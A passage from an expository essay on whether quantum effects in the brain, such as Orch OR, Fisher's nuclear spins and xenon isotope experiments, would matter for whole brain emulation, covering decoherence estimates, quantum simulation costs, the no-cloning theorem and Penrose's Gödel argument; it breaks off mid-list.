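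*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) summarises a broader argument by the physicist Henry Stapp. The pattern of activity that a brain settles into can depend on a few synapses, whose behaviour can depend on the positions of a few calcium atoms. If the atoms are in superpositions, the whole brain should enter a superposition of many patterns. But decoherence would break this up almost at once, leaving one pattern, seemingly picked at random. This randomness would make a person less predictable but no better at thinking, and the heat in brain tissue already supplies plenty of randomness.

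### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The best-known theory that gives coherence a job in the brain is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that human understanding cannot be a computation, developed it with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They place the quantum process in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. The wall of a microtubule consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. The theory works as follows:

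1. Each tubulin molecule can take either of two shapes, and the state of an electron inside it controls which. When the electron is in a superposition, so is the shape.
2. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition and act as a quantum computer. Meanwhile a gel of another protein, actin, surrounds the microtubule and isolates it.
3. The two shapes put the protein's mass in slightly different places. Mass curves space and time, so the superposition contains two different curvatures. Penrose proposes that this is unstable and that the superposition collapses by itself.
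4. The collapse leaves every tubulin in one definite shape. The gel turns liquid again, and the shapes influence what the neuron does. Penrose and Hameroff hold that each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

The time before collapse is

t = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of mass. More tubulins mean a larger E and an earlier collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, trace how the numbers have changed. In 1996 Penrose and Hameroff chose 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. This required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain. Their 2014 version allowed a collapse after only 10^−7 seconds, which requires about 10^15 tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain.

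The later version of Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires quantum coherence to last for much less time than the earlier version did, but perceptions take hundreds of milliseconds. To connect these timescales, they suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly matching musical notes do.

### Tegmark's calculation

Tegmark, a physicist, calculated how long superpositions in the brain could last. The first case was a neuron that is both firing and not firing. A neuron fires when sodium ions rush in through its membrane, so in this superposition each of those ions is both inside and outside the cell. The number of ions is

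N = A ε₀ ΔU / (q h)

where A is the area of bare membrane, ε₀ is a constant of electricity, ΔU is the change in voltage, q is the charge of one ion and h is the thickness of the membrane. Tegmark took an axon 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, with insulation over all but a thousandth of its surface. The voltage changes by 0.1 volts across a membrane 8 nanometres thick, which gives about a million ions.

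Other ions and water molecules constantly collide with them. One collision is enough to fix an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, the typical wavelength of the particle that hit it. The two positions in the superposition are about 10 nanometres apart, so a single collision settles which side of the membrane the ion is on. An ion has a collision roughly every 10^−14 seconds, and a collision with any one of the million destroys the whole superposition. It therefore lasts about

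10^−14 seconds ÷ 10^6 = 10^−20 seconds

Even without any collisions, the electric forces from nearby ions would destroy it in about 10^−19 seconds.

Tegmark's second case was a microtubule. Some physicists had suggested that a kink, a boundary where the electric polarity of the tubulins reverses, can travel along the tube. Tegmark imagined a kink in two places at once and, to be cautious, counted only the electric force from the nearest ion outside the tube. The coherence time is then about

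τ = a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here a is the distance to that ion, m is its mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of charges in the kink, g is Coulomb's constant, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. With N about 1,000 and both a and s close to the width of a microtubule, τ is about 10^−13 seconds.

Neural processes and thoughts take far longer, typically 10^−3 to 10^−1 seconds. Even the microtubule loses coherence ten billion times too soon to affect a millisecond-long event. Tegmark's estimates are rough, but changing the size of the neuron or the charge on the kink moves them by only a few powers of ten. A neuron that needed only a single ion to fire would still lose coherence in 10^−14 seconds.

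Tegmark also argued more generally that any well-protected quantum system in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is less convincing as an argument about thinking, because a quantum computer also loses coherence when it passes its answer to ordinary electronics, but by then it has done the calculation. Ruling out quantum thinking altogether would require examining each proposed mechanism separately.

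### The reply, and criticism of the reply

Hagan and colleagues, who include Hameroff, agreed that a neuron could not stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. They said that Orch OR had never required it. It does not require a kink in two places either, because in their theory the superposition is between two shapes of the same tubulin molecule. They recalculated the coherence time with three changes:

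- They reduced the separation s from 24 nanometres to the width of an atomic nucleus, which is about ten million times smaller.
- They replaced the kink's total charge with the electric dipole of tubulin, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread, because ions gather round a charged protein and cancel most of its charge at a distance.
- They allowed for the way water and protein weaken electric forces, by a factor of 10.

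The result was a coherence time of 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They added that if a gel of actin kept stray ions hundreds of nanometres away, coherence could last 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds, long enough to be relevant to a neuron's activity. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as a power supply does in a laser at room temperature.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the smaller separation. Putting 24 nanometres back into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives a coherence time of only about 4 × 10^−11 seconds. Such a small separation also creates a problem for the theory. Heat makes the atoms in a protein vibrate over distances thousands of times larger than a nucleus. Two shapes that differ by so little stay coherent because the surrounding ions can hardly respond to the difference, but then the neighbouring tubulins can hardly respond to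 it either, and the quantum computation depends on their response.

The calculation also uses the dipole of one tubulin, while Orch OR requires a billion or more in superposition together. If every tubulin adds to the rate of decoherence, as every ion does in Tegmark's first case, a billion of them would shorten the decoherence time from 10^−4 seconds back to 10^−13 seconds.

Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula, which has √T in the numerator, predicts that coherence lasts longer in warmer tissue, when in reality cold preserves it. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, answered that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero, where a different formula gives the expected behaviour. The approximation is sound at body temperature.

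Rosa and Faber thought that some biological process in the brain might build up quantum coherence, and that its loss through ordinary decoherence might produce consciousness. But they concluded that Penrose's gravitational collapse could not be the cause, because decoherence would happen first.

| Estimate by | What is in superposition | Coherence time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^−20 to 10^−19 |
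| Tegmark | A kink at two places in a microtubule | 10^−13 |
| Hagan and colleagues | Two shapes of tubulin | 10^−5 to 10^−4 |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, inside an actin gel | 10^−2 to 10^−1 |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule, treated as a charge | 10^−9 |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule, treated as a dipole | 10^−16 |

Estimates of coherence time in microtubules differ by a factor of up to 10^15, so the answer depends heavily on what each author assumed. Only the estimate that assumes a protective gel reaches the timescales on which neurons work. Even a long coherence time would leave most of the theory unproven. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), a survey, notes that nobody understands well how quantum events in microtubules would lead to large-scale brain function, and calls the connection to consciousness speculative.

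### Fisher's nuclear spins

In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a mechanism that avoids most of Tegmark's objections. It uses the spins of atomic nuclei, the property that makes some nuclei behave like tiny magnets. A phosphorus nucleus sits deep inside its atom and is hardly affected by collisions or electric fields, so its spin can stay coherent for much longer than the position of an ion. Phosphorus is also common in the brain, as part of phosphate.

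Fisher suggests that some chemical reactions leave the phosphorus nuclei of two phosphates entangled. The phosphates then combine with calcium into clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Entangled partners can end up in separate clusters, which different neurons may take in. Whether clusters bind depends on the spins of their phosphorus nuclei. When they bind, they release calcium, which causes a neuron to release neurotransmitter. Entanglement would therefore make two distant neurons release neurotransmitter at the same time.

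Of these proposals, Fisher's has the clearest connection to thinking. If it is right, entanglement helps determine which neurons signal together, and a brain model that left out entanglement would get some of those signals wrong.

Fisher expected the spins to stay coherent for seconds, minutes or longer, but Ma and Wang report that later calculations are less favourable. Player and Hore (2018) included the magnetic forces between nuclei in the same cluster and found that entanglement would probably not last even for seconds. Other chemists have calculated that the clusters would be less symmetrical than Fisher assumed, which would protect the spins less well, or that a different cluster would form instead. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, either in a test tube or in an animal.

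Experimenters have looked for indirect signs of quantum effects by comparing isotopes, which are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions but can have different nuclear spins. In 2020 Chen and colleagues injected the brains of anaesthetised mice with a substance that binds calcium, which deepened the anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed the effect, and calcium-43, which has a nuclear spin, worked the same as calcium-40, which has none. This is only indirect evidence against Fisher's proposal, because the experiment measured depth of anaesthesia and did not examine phosphorus.

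Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has given a more encouraging result. Its two isotopes had different effects on hyperactive animals in an experiment Fisher helped run, also published in 2020. But a lithium-7 atom is about a sixth heavier than a lithium-6 atom, a large difference for isotopes. When other researchers found that the two isotopes affected calcium phosphate slightly differently in the laboratory, they attributed the difference to the energy of atomic vibrations, which depends on mass.

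### Xenon and anaesthesia

The most discussed isotope experiment used xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything but works as an anaesthetic. Li, Lu and colleagues reported it in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018). They gave each of four groups of 20 male mice a different isotope. Xenon is too weak to use alone, so the mice also breathed 0.5 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. The researchers turned each mouse on its back and recorded whether it could right itself. For each isotope, they calculated the concentration at which half the mice could not.

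| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Measured with isoflurane | Calculated for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

Mice needed nearly 50 per cent more of the xenon isotopes that have a nuclear spin than of those that don't. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 per cent, so mass is unlikely to explain the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues suggested that xenon with a spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own effect.

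The margins of error in the last column are too small. The researchers in effect multiplied the measured values by about 4.6 to get that column, but they didn't multiply the margins as they should have. In the measured values, the margins for the two kinds of xenon overlap.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, consider the signal robust but say that every interpretation of it, including their own, depends on whether others can reproduce it. A repeat may come from a Google programme on quantum science and biology, which has $10 million for research at five universities (University of Arizona, *Google selects U of A for quantum research group*). The Arizona team will study the effects of xenon isotopes (Phoenix Bioscience Core, *Google selects U of A for quantum research group*,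 2026).

If the result is correct, nuclear spin affects how an anaesthetic works. That would not show that the brain uses long-lived coherence, because at least two explanations don't require it. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose that xenon alters a chemical reaction involving a radical pair, which is two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The electrons' spins switch back and forth between two joint arrangements that lead to different chemical products, and a nearby magnetic nucleus changes the timing. Many biologists suspect that birds use radical pairs to sense the Earth's magnetic field.

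Wang and Ozturk object that light creates the radical pairs in birds, whereas the inside of a mammal's brain is dark, and that nobody has found such pairs where anaesthetics bind. They propose instead that xenon's spin affects how easily it enters its binding site. Electrons with one direction of spin pass more easily through left-handed or right-handed molecules, such as proteins, and xenon's nucleus interacts with its electrons. Their model reproduces the difference between the isotopes, but they built it to do so and did not identify the molecules involved. They suggest testing whether some isotopes dissolve better in oil than others, and whether pure samples of each isotope block a nerve receptor equally well.

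### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, anaesthetics should work by disrupting those processes, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex. After several sessions, they injected the rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The people doing the timing did not know when the rats had received the drug.

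After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer. The main weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it, and rats can build up a tolerance to isoflurane. There was no control group that went through the same schedule with dummy injections only.

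Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds, but their control data allow for a larger share. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over a longer period. In a later series of sessions, those rats slowed by about 4.5 seconds a day. At that rate, they would slow by 72 seconds over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues used for their estimate, enough to account for the entire effect. Other comparisons in the same data suggest much less tolerance or none.

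Other studies offer some support for the finding. Ma and Wang report that Li, You and colleagues (2025) broadly reproduced it in mice with different microtubule drugs. In an earlier study of breast cancer surgery, patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkillers and had a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut, but they did not need more anaesthetic.

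Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, uses the anaesthesia results as evidence for Orch OR. Wiest is the last author of the rat study, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, calls the mouse results a dramatic confirmation. Neither experiment measured quantum effects, and at most the results would confirm that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. Neurons also use microtubules to transport materials and to change their synapses, and a drug that interfered with either process could change the response to an anaesthetic.

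### Light in microtubules

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2023 Kalra and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on microtubules in solution and found that the absorbed energy moved about 6.6 nanometres from one tryptophan to another. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Kalra's team suggested that the anaesthetics change how the surrounding material weakens the electric forces between tryptophans.

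In 2024 Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in large networks of tryptophan. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of an absorbed photon and release it together, faster than any of them would alone. Ma and Wang describe networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans, in which microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light they absorbed than they would have if the tryptophans had emitted independently. This is a quantum effect in a protein structure at room temperature, which is good evidence that warmth and water don't rule out all such effects.

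It is much weaker evidence about thinking, because the experimenters supplied the ultraviolet light and worked with isolated proteins rather than living brains. Ma and Wang cite an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10^−8 seconds, mention reports of longer ones, and consider 10^−8 to 10^−6 seconds a reasonable range for coherence there. Even 10^−6 seconds is about a thousand times shorter than a nerve impulse. Energy can also remain in a molecule after coherence has gone, so the coherence may be even briefer. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to Orch OR, calls for direct measurements of coherence in microtubules. It also proposes a useful test. If superradiance has anything to do with consciousness, anaesthetics should weaken it at the doses doctors use, and it should recover when the anaesthetic is removed. A positive result still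 wouldn't show whether neurons use the light for anything.

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported electrical vibrations in microtubules at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles a second. In cultured neurons, it found that altering the vibrations changed when the cells fired. If other laboratories confirm this, microtubules play a more direct part in nerve signalling than most neuroscientists think. But ordinary objects also vibrate, so the vibrations alone would not show that the process is quantum.

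### Signals in brain scans

Kerskens and López-Pérez (2022) claimed to have detected entanglement in living human brains. They borrowed an idea from proposed tests of quantum gravity. If two well-understood quantum objects become entangled, and their only connection is through some unknown third thing, then the third thing must also be quantum. In their version, the well-understood objects were the nuclear spins of hydrogen in the brain, which ordinary MRI scanners measure, and the unknown thing was some process in the brain.

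Researchers programmed a scanner to suppress the usual signals and scanned people who were awake. A small signal remained, which rose and fell with each heartbeat. The researchers interpreted it as a sign of entangled spins. Ma and Wang report that the signal appeared to weaken when people lost consciousness, and that the complexity of related signals correlated with scores on memory tests. Wiest counts this as direct evidence of a large entangled state in the brain.

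A published critique gave more ordinary explanations. Each heartbeat moves blood and makes the brain pulsate, which affects many kinds of MRI signal. Hydrogen spins also influence one another magnetically over long distances, which can produce similar signals without entanglement. Small changes to the scanner's settings could create or remove the signal. Kerskens and López-Pérez replied that they had controlled for these effects, and asked other centres to check. By April 2026 no independent group had published a confirmation. Ma and Wang recommend scanning a lifeless test object with the same settings, which should give no signal if the original interpretation is right.

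If the interpretation is right, something in the conscious brain can entangle nuclear spins. That would be a remarkable discovery, but the scans do not show what does the entangling. A correlation with memory scores would not show that entanglement helps people remember, because heart rate and blood flow also vary with alertness and age.

### Gravity and collapse

Orch OR also depends on the claim that gravity makes superpositions collapse. Physicists can test this without neurons, by looking for signs of such a collapse in the laboratory. They have found none so far, and the first experiments "have come up short", according to Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*.

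The tests are difficult because ordinary decoherence is much faster than gravitational collapse. Rosa and Faber give figures for a drop of water about a hundredth of a millimetre across. By Penrose's calculation, gravity would collapse a superposition of the drop in about a millionth of a second, but decoherence typically takes 10^−23 seconds for a drop of roughly that size. An experimenter has to isolate an object almost perfectly before gravity could have any visible effect, and Orch OR requires similar isolation inside a cell.

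A positive result would support one step of Orch OR but would not show whether microtubules stay coherent. If physicists ruled out Penrose's kind of collapse, Orch OR would lose its proposed process for producing conscious moments. Fisher's proposal would be unaffected, because it does not involve gravity.

### Koch's scepticism and the experiments with Neven

In a 2006 essay in Nature, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp argued that the brain is a poor place for quantum computing because it is warm, wet and in constant contact with its surroundings. Nerve impulses and synapses involve thousands of ions or molecules, which would destroy any coherent state, so neurons can send one another only classical signals. This argument is stronger than one from temperature alone because it applies even if some molecule inside a neuron is well protected from its surroundings.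 Fisher's clusters would avoid this objection only by carrying entanglement between neurons without nerve impulses.

Koch still holds this view. The Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* quotes his recent book, in which he calls the brain "hardly conducive to subtle quantum interactions". But he also thinks evolution could exploit anything physics allows, and he has joined Hartmut Neven, who heads Google's quantum computing laboratory, to look for evidence.

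Neven and colleagues reverse part of Penrose's theory by conjecturing that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, not when it collapses. They also leave gravity out. They argue that if a collapse gave all the particles in an entangled group an experience at once, people could in principle use those experiences to send messages faster than light. If only the first particle to be measured had the experience, observers moving at different speeds could disagree about which one that was.

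The conjecture is about experience rather than ability, and Neven and colleagues say that intelligence and consciousness are not obviously related. The conjecture could be true even if the brain did all its reasoning with ordinary chemistry and electricity. It also implies that very simple physical systems have some experience, which makes it hard to test by observing behaviour.

The team plans first to repeat the xenon work on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Flies are cheap enough to use in large numbers, so the results should be much more reliable than those from 20 mice per isotope. Xenon does not fully anaesthetise flies at normal pressure, so the team will measure the pressure at which each isotope stops them moving.

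Another experiment would test whether living material can carry entanglement. The team would connect two quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule, a protein or a nerve cell, with no other link between them. If the bits became entangled, the material would have to be quantum. This would be better evidence than the brain scans because the experimenters would control both ends of the connection. Even so, entanglement in the laboratory would not show that a brain ever uses it.

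The most ambitious plan is to link a person's brain to a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience becomes richer. Koch does not expect anyone to do this in his lifetime.

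## What would follow for emulation if quantum effects did matter?

If experiments showed that quantum effects influence thinking, the consequences for emulation would depend on what those effects do. In the mildest case, they would only add randomness, for example by affecting when an ion channel opens. An emulation could then simulate them with random numbers, as it can the brain's other noise.

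Sandberg and Bostrom's one reservation about random numbers was that the brain's noise might contain a hidden pattern, which a quantum origin would make less likely. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains that experiments on entangled particles give strong evidence against any hidden pattern behind quantum events, given a few general assumptions, such as that no influence travels faster than light. The random numbers could also be generated in advance. Kent imagines isolated emulations that read theirs from a prepared list, so that copies with the same list live exactly the same life.

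Coherence inside a single molecule would add little difficulty either. A commenter on lukeprog's LessWrong post *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?* (2011) points out that chlorophyll depends on quantum mechanics, but anyone who knows its properties can simulate a tree without further quantum calculations. The same should work for ion pumps, and for the radical pairs that may explain the xenon experiment. Two electrons and ten nuclei with two spin states each have 2^12 joint spin states, so a computer can track them with 4,096 numbers, and the brain model needs only the resulting reaction rates.

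### Why large entangled systems are hard to simulate

Emulation becomes much harder if many particles share one quantum state and the brain computes with it. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, which physicists write as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β are called amplitudes, and the squares of their sizes are the chances that a measurement will give 0 or 1. Two entangled qubits need four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three need eight, and n qubits need 2^n.

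At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the amplitudes for 50 qubits takes 18 million gigabytes. Storing them for 69 qubits would fill nearly all the world's disks, tapes and memory chips. A system of 266 qubits would have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered quantum computation in microtubules, and estimated that a human brain contains 10^16 of them. If each one stored a single qubit, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^16) amplitudes to simulate them, a number with about three million billion digits. They call this physically intractable. They also consider a milder case, in which only the microtubules inside the same cell compute together. The brain would then contain 10^11 connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. This would hardly make the simulation easier for an ordinary computer, because the number of amplitudes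 for one cell alone has about 39,000 digits.

These figures are for the worst case. If each qubit is entangled with only a few others, programs can use a compressed description called a tensor network, which takes much less memory. Some highly entangled systems are also easy to simulate because the operations on them are simple. Noise usually helps too, since it destroys entanglement. An ordinary computer would fail only if the brain used its qubits in a way that allowed no shortcut like these, as a good quantum computer does.

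Aaronson doubts that the brain does quantum computing, partly because the tasks quantum computers are known to be good at, such as factoring large numbers, are a poor match for what people are good at. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt it because a large brain would seem unnecessary if each cell had so much computing power, given how much energy neurons use. They make the same objection to an estimate in which microtubules compute without quantum effects, at 10^28 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Even 10^28 FLOP/s is far less than simulating every atom would take.

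### Could a quantum computer do it?

A quantum computer does not need to store the long list of amplitudes, because its own qubits can take on the state it is simulating. Simulating a system of n qubits therefore takes only about n qubits, plus some spare ones for the calculation.

The computer also has to make the state change as it would in nature. Forces act between a few particles at a time, so a program can apply them one after another in very short turns. Suppose that e^(−iAt) stands for the change that one force would produce by itself in time t, and e^(−iBt) for the change that another would produce. When both act together, the result is approximately

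e^(−i(A+B)t) ≈ (e^(−iAt/r) e^(−iBt/r))^r

where r is the number of turns. More turns make the error smaller. The amount of work grows with the number of particles and the length of time, but it does not double with every added particle. As far as anyone knows, Aaronson writes, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the whole universe in this way, given its starting state.

Each run of a quantum computer gives one result at random, with probabilities set by the amplitudes. Many applications need millions of runs to build up statistics, but an emulation would need only one, because it has to produce just one of the lives the person might have lived.

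Existing machines are tiny by comparison. IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that IBM's current Nighthawk processor can carry out more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits, and that the company plans a system with 1,040 qubits for 2027. These are physical qubits, which are prone to frequent errors. To protect the information, engineers spread it over several of them, which together form one logical qubit.

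IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, and found that many leading classical methods would have taken impractically long. The task was a test of computing power with no practical use. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* describes IBM's next large goal, a machine that can perform 100 million operations.

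| Machine or model | Qubits | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum's Helios, 2026 | 98 | Physical |
| IBM's Nighthawk r2, 2026 | 120 | Physical |
| IBM and University of Chicago experiment, 2026 | 70 | Logical |
| IBM's Starling, planned for 2029 | About 200 | Logical |
| One cell, in Sandberg and Bostrom's milder case | 130,000 | Logical |
| Whole brain, at one qubit per microtubule | 10^16 | Logical |

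The number of physical qubits in quantum computers that use single neutral atoms as qubits has grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year, according to Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*. If logical qubits increased at the same rate from 200 in 2029, a machine could have enough for one cell by about 2040 and for a whole brain in the early 2080s. But nobody knows whether growth can continue that long, and Menssen and colleagues are unsure whether it will last even until machines have the 10^5 to 10^6 physical qubits they expect useful work to require.

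Errors would also have to become much rarer. In a memory test described in Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, Helios made an estimated five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, against 772 for Google's Willow chip. If 10^16 logical qubits each failed at the Helios rate, every round would produce 50 billion errors. An emulation might tolerate some errors, since a brain's own qubits would presumably make them too.

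All this assumes that only the microtubules need quantum treatment. Giving each of the brain's 10^26 atoms even one qubit would take ten billion times as many qubits as simulating the microtubules alone.

### What a scanner could not record

The uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a velocity. For a particle of mass m, the uncertainties in position and velocity satisfy

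Δx × Δv ≥ ħ / 2m

If a scanner located a carbon atom to within 0.01 nanometres, the atom's velocity would be uncertain by at least 265 metres per second, more than half its typical speed along one direction at body temperature. This uncertainty does no harm for most of the brain, because a simulation can give the atoms random velocities.

In a 1932 lecture that Aaronson quotes, the physicist Niels Bohr argued that examining an animal's organs closely enough to find out what single atoms were doing would kill it. This objection doesn't apply to destructive scanning, which starts with a dead brain. But if the brain stored something important in an unknown quantum state, the scanner would still be limited by the no-cloning theorem, under which no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

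The proof is short. Suppose a machine can copy both 0 and 1, so that it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that what happens to a superposition follows from what happens to each part separately. Given the qubit α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies of the qubit would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

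The two results match only if α or β is zero, which means the qubit was not in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

The no-cloning theorem still allows copying of ordinary information, such as which neurons are connected, and of any quantum state that someone already knows how to prepare. The electrons in most molecules are in their lowest-energy state, which a computer can in principle calculate from the positions of the nuclei, so the scanner doesn't need to measure the electrons.

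A scanner could also move an unknown state without copying it, by quantum teleportation. This would require an extra particle, entangled in advance with a qubit in the computer. A joint measurement on the brain's qubit and the extra particle gives two ordinary bits, which the computer uses to put its own qubit into the original state. The measurement destroys the state in the brain. Even if someone could do this for every important qubit while it was still coherent, each brain would yield only one emulation, with no backups. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic effects of copyable brains could be immense, but much of that value would disappear if emulations couldn't be copied.

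They also judged that quantum computation in the brain would rule out all the scanning methods then under discussion. This may be too pessimistic, because the brain could compute with quantum states without using them for long-term storage. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, superpositions last 25 milliseconds or less, and each collapse leaves the tubulins in definite shapes. Anything a person remembers for longer must be stored in those shapes or in other ordinary structures, which the no-cloning theorem does not prevent a scan from copying. If the theory is right, running the emulation might take a quantum computer, or something stranger, but a conventional scan could still record memories.

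### Aaronson's argument about prediction and identity

Aaronson argues that unclonable quantum details could matter if the brain's activity magnified them, though he does not think the brain is a quantum computer. For example, a photon might slightly change the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, so that the channel opens, a neuron fires and, perhaps half a minute later, the person makes a different choice. Nobody knows how often this happens, or how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events rather than ordinary heat.

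Ordinary quantum chance would not prevent prediction in Aaronson's sense, because a predictor could still give the correct odds for each choice. He therefore considers a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which nobody can know even the odds. It would come from what he calls freebits, qubits whose state nobody can work out from any record in the surrounding world. If a qubit comes from a laser, for example, a predictor can examine the laser and calculate the odds. A freebit would have to trace back to the beginning of the universe without any such source along the way for the predictor to examine. Measuring the freebit directly would disturb it, and the no-cloning theorem rules out measuring a copy instead.

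Aaronson is himself sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and testable. One possible carrier of freebits is the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. But hot gas emitted it about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and that gas may count as a source that a predictor could have examined. It would also be odd if people became more predictable in a deep mine because the rock blocked this radiation. The picture would be false if physicists showed that every quantum state affecting the brain comes from a source that a predictor could have examined. It would also be doubtful if the brain took too long to magnify small events, or if those events left other large traces from which a predictor could learn about them.

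One objection is that brains are hard to predict for much more ordinary reasons, so there is no need for the no-cloning theorem. Aaronson replies that only a law of physics would stop people who believe in uploading, because they can answer any practical difficulty by imagining better technology, such as scanning robots the size of molecules.

The argument bears on personal identity because Aaronson sees no practical difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of that person. If a machine scanned someone on Earth and built a duplicate on Mars, it would be hard to say whether the original should be destroyed, or which of the two the person should expect to be. These questions do not arise if nobody can copy a mind accurately enough. Aaronson adds that this is no evidence that minds are uncopyable, since the truth may be inconvenient for philosophers.

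None of this is a serious obstacle to human-level machine intelligence. In Aaronson's picture, freebits help determine which choice a person makes, but they need not explain how the brain is organised or why it can reason. A scanner could record the ordinary structure, and programmers could fill in the unclonable details with random values. Aaronson accepts that such a "mockup" might fool the person's closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades. He also accepts that it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. The mockup would then be a capable machine, even if it was not the person who was scanned.

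Alan Turing came close to distinguishing between predicting one particular brain and producing something that behaves like a brain. In a 1951 radio talk, he mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's view that quantum uncertainty makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict a brain by calculation. Yet a year earlier he had written that a judge in the Turing test could not take advantage of the difference between a digital machine and a continuous one. Aaronson points out that the two remarks are compatible, because predicting a particular brain is much harder than imitating brains in general.

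### Penrose's argument that no computer would be enough

Penrose's theory would have the most serious consequences for emulation. He holds that the collapse of superpositions follows a law that no algorithm can reproduce. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* describes his view that such laws most probably lie in the "no-man's-land" between classical and quantum physics. A quantum computer would not help, because it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can calculate a quantum computer's amplitudes, given enough time and memory.

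Penrose reached this view through logic, not through observations of the brain. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Gödel himself drew a cautious conclusion, which *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts. Either the human mind is more than a finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that nobody can ever solve. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that the mind is definitely not a machine, and Penrose developed the argument in books published from 1989 onwards. In outline, it goes as follows:

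1. Suppose a computer could apply some set of rules, F, that captures everything mathematicians are able to establish.
2. Gödel's method produces a sentence, G, which in effect says "F does not prove this sentence".
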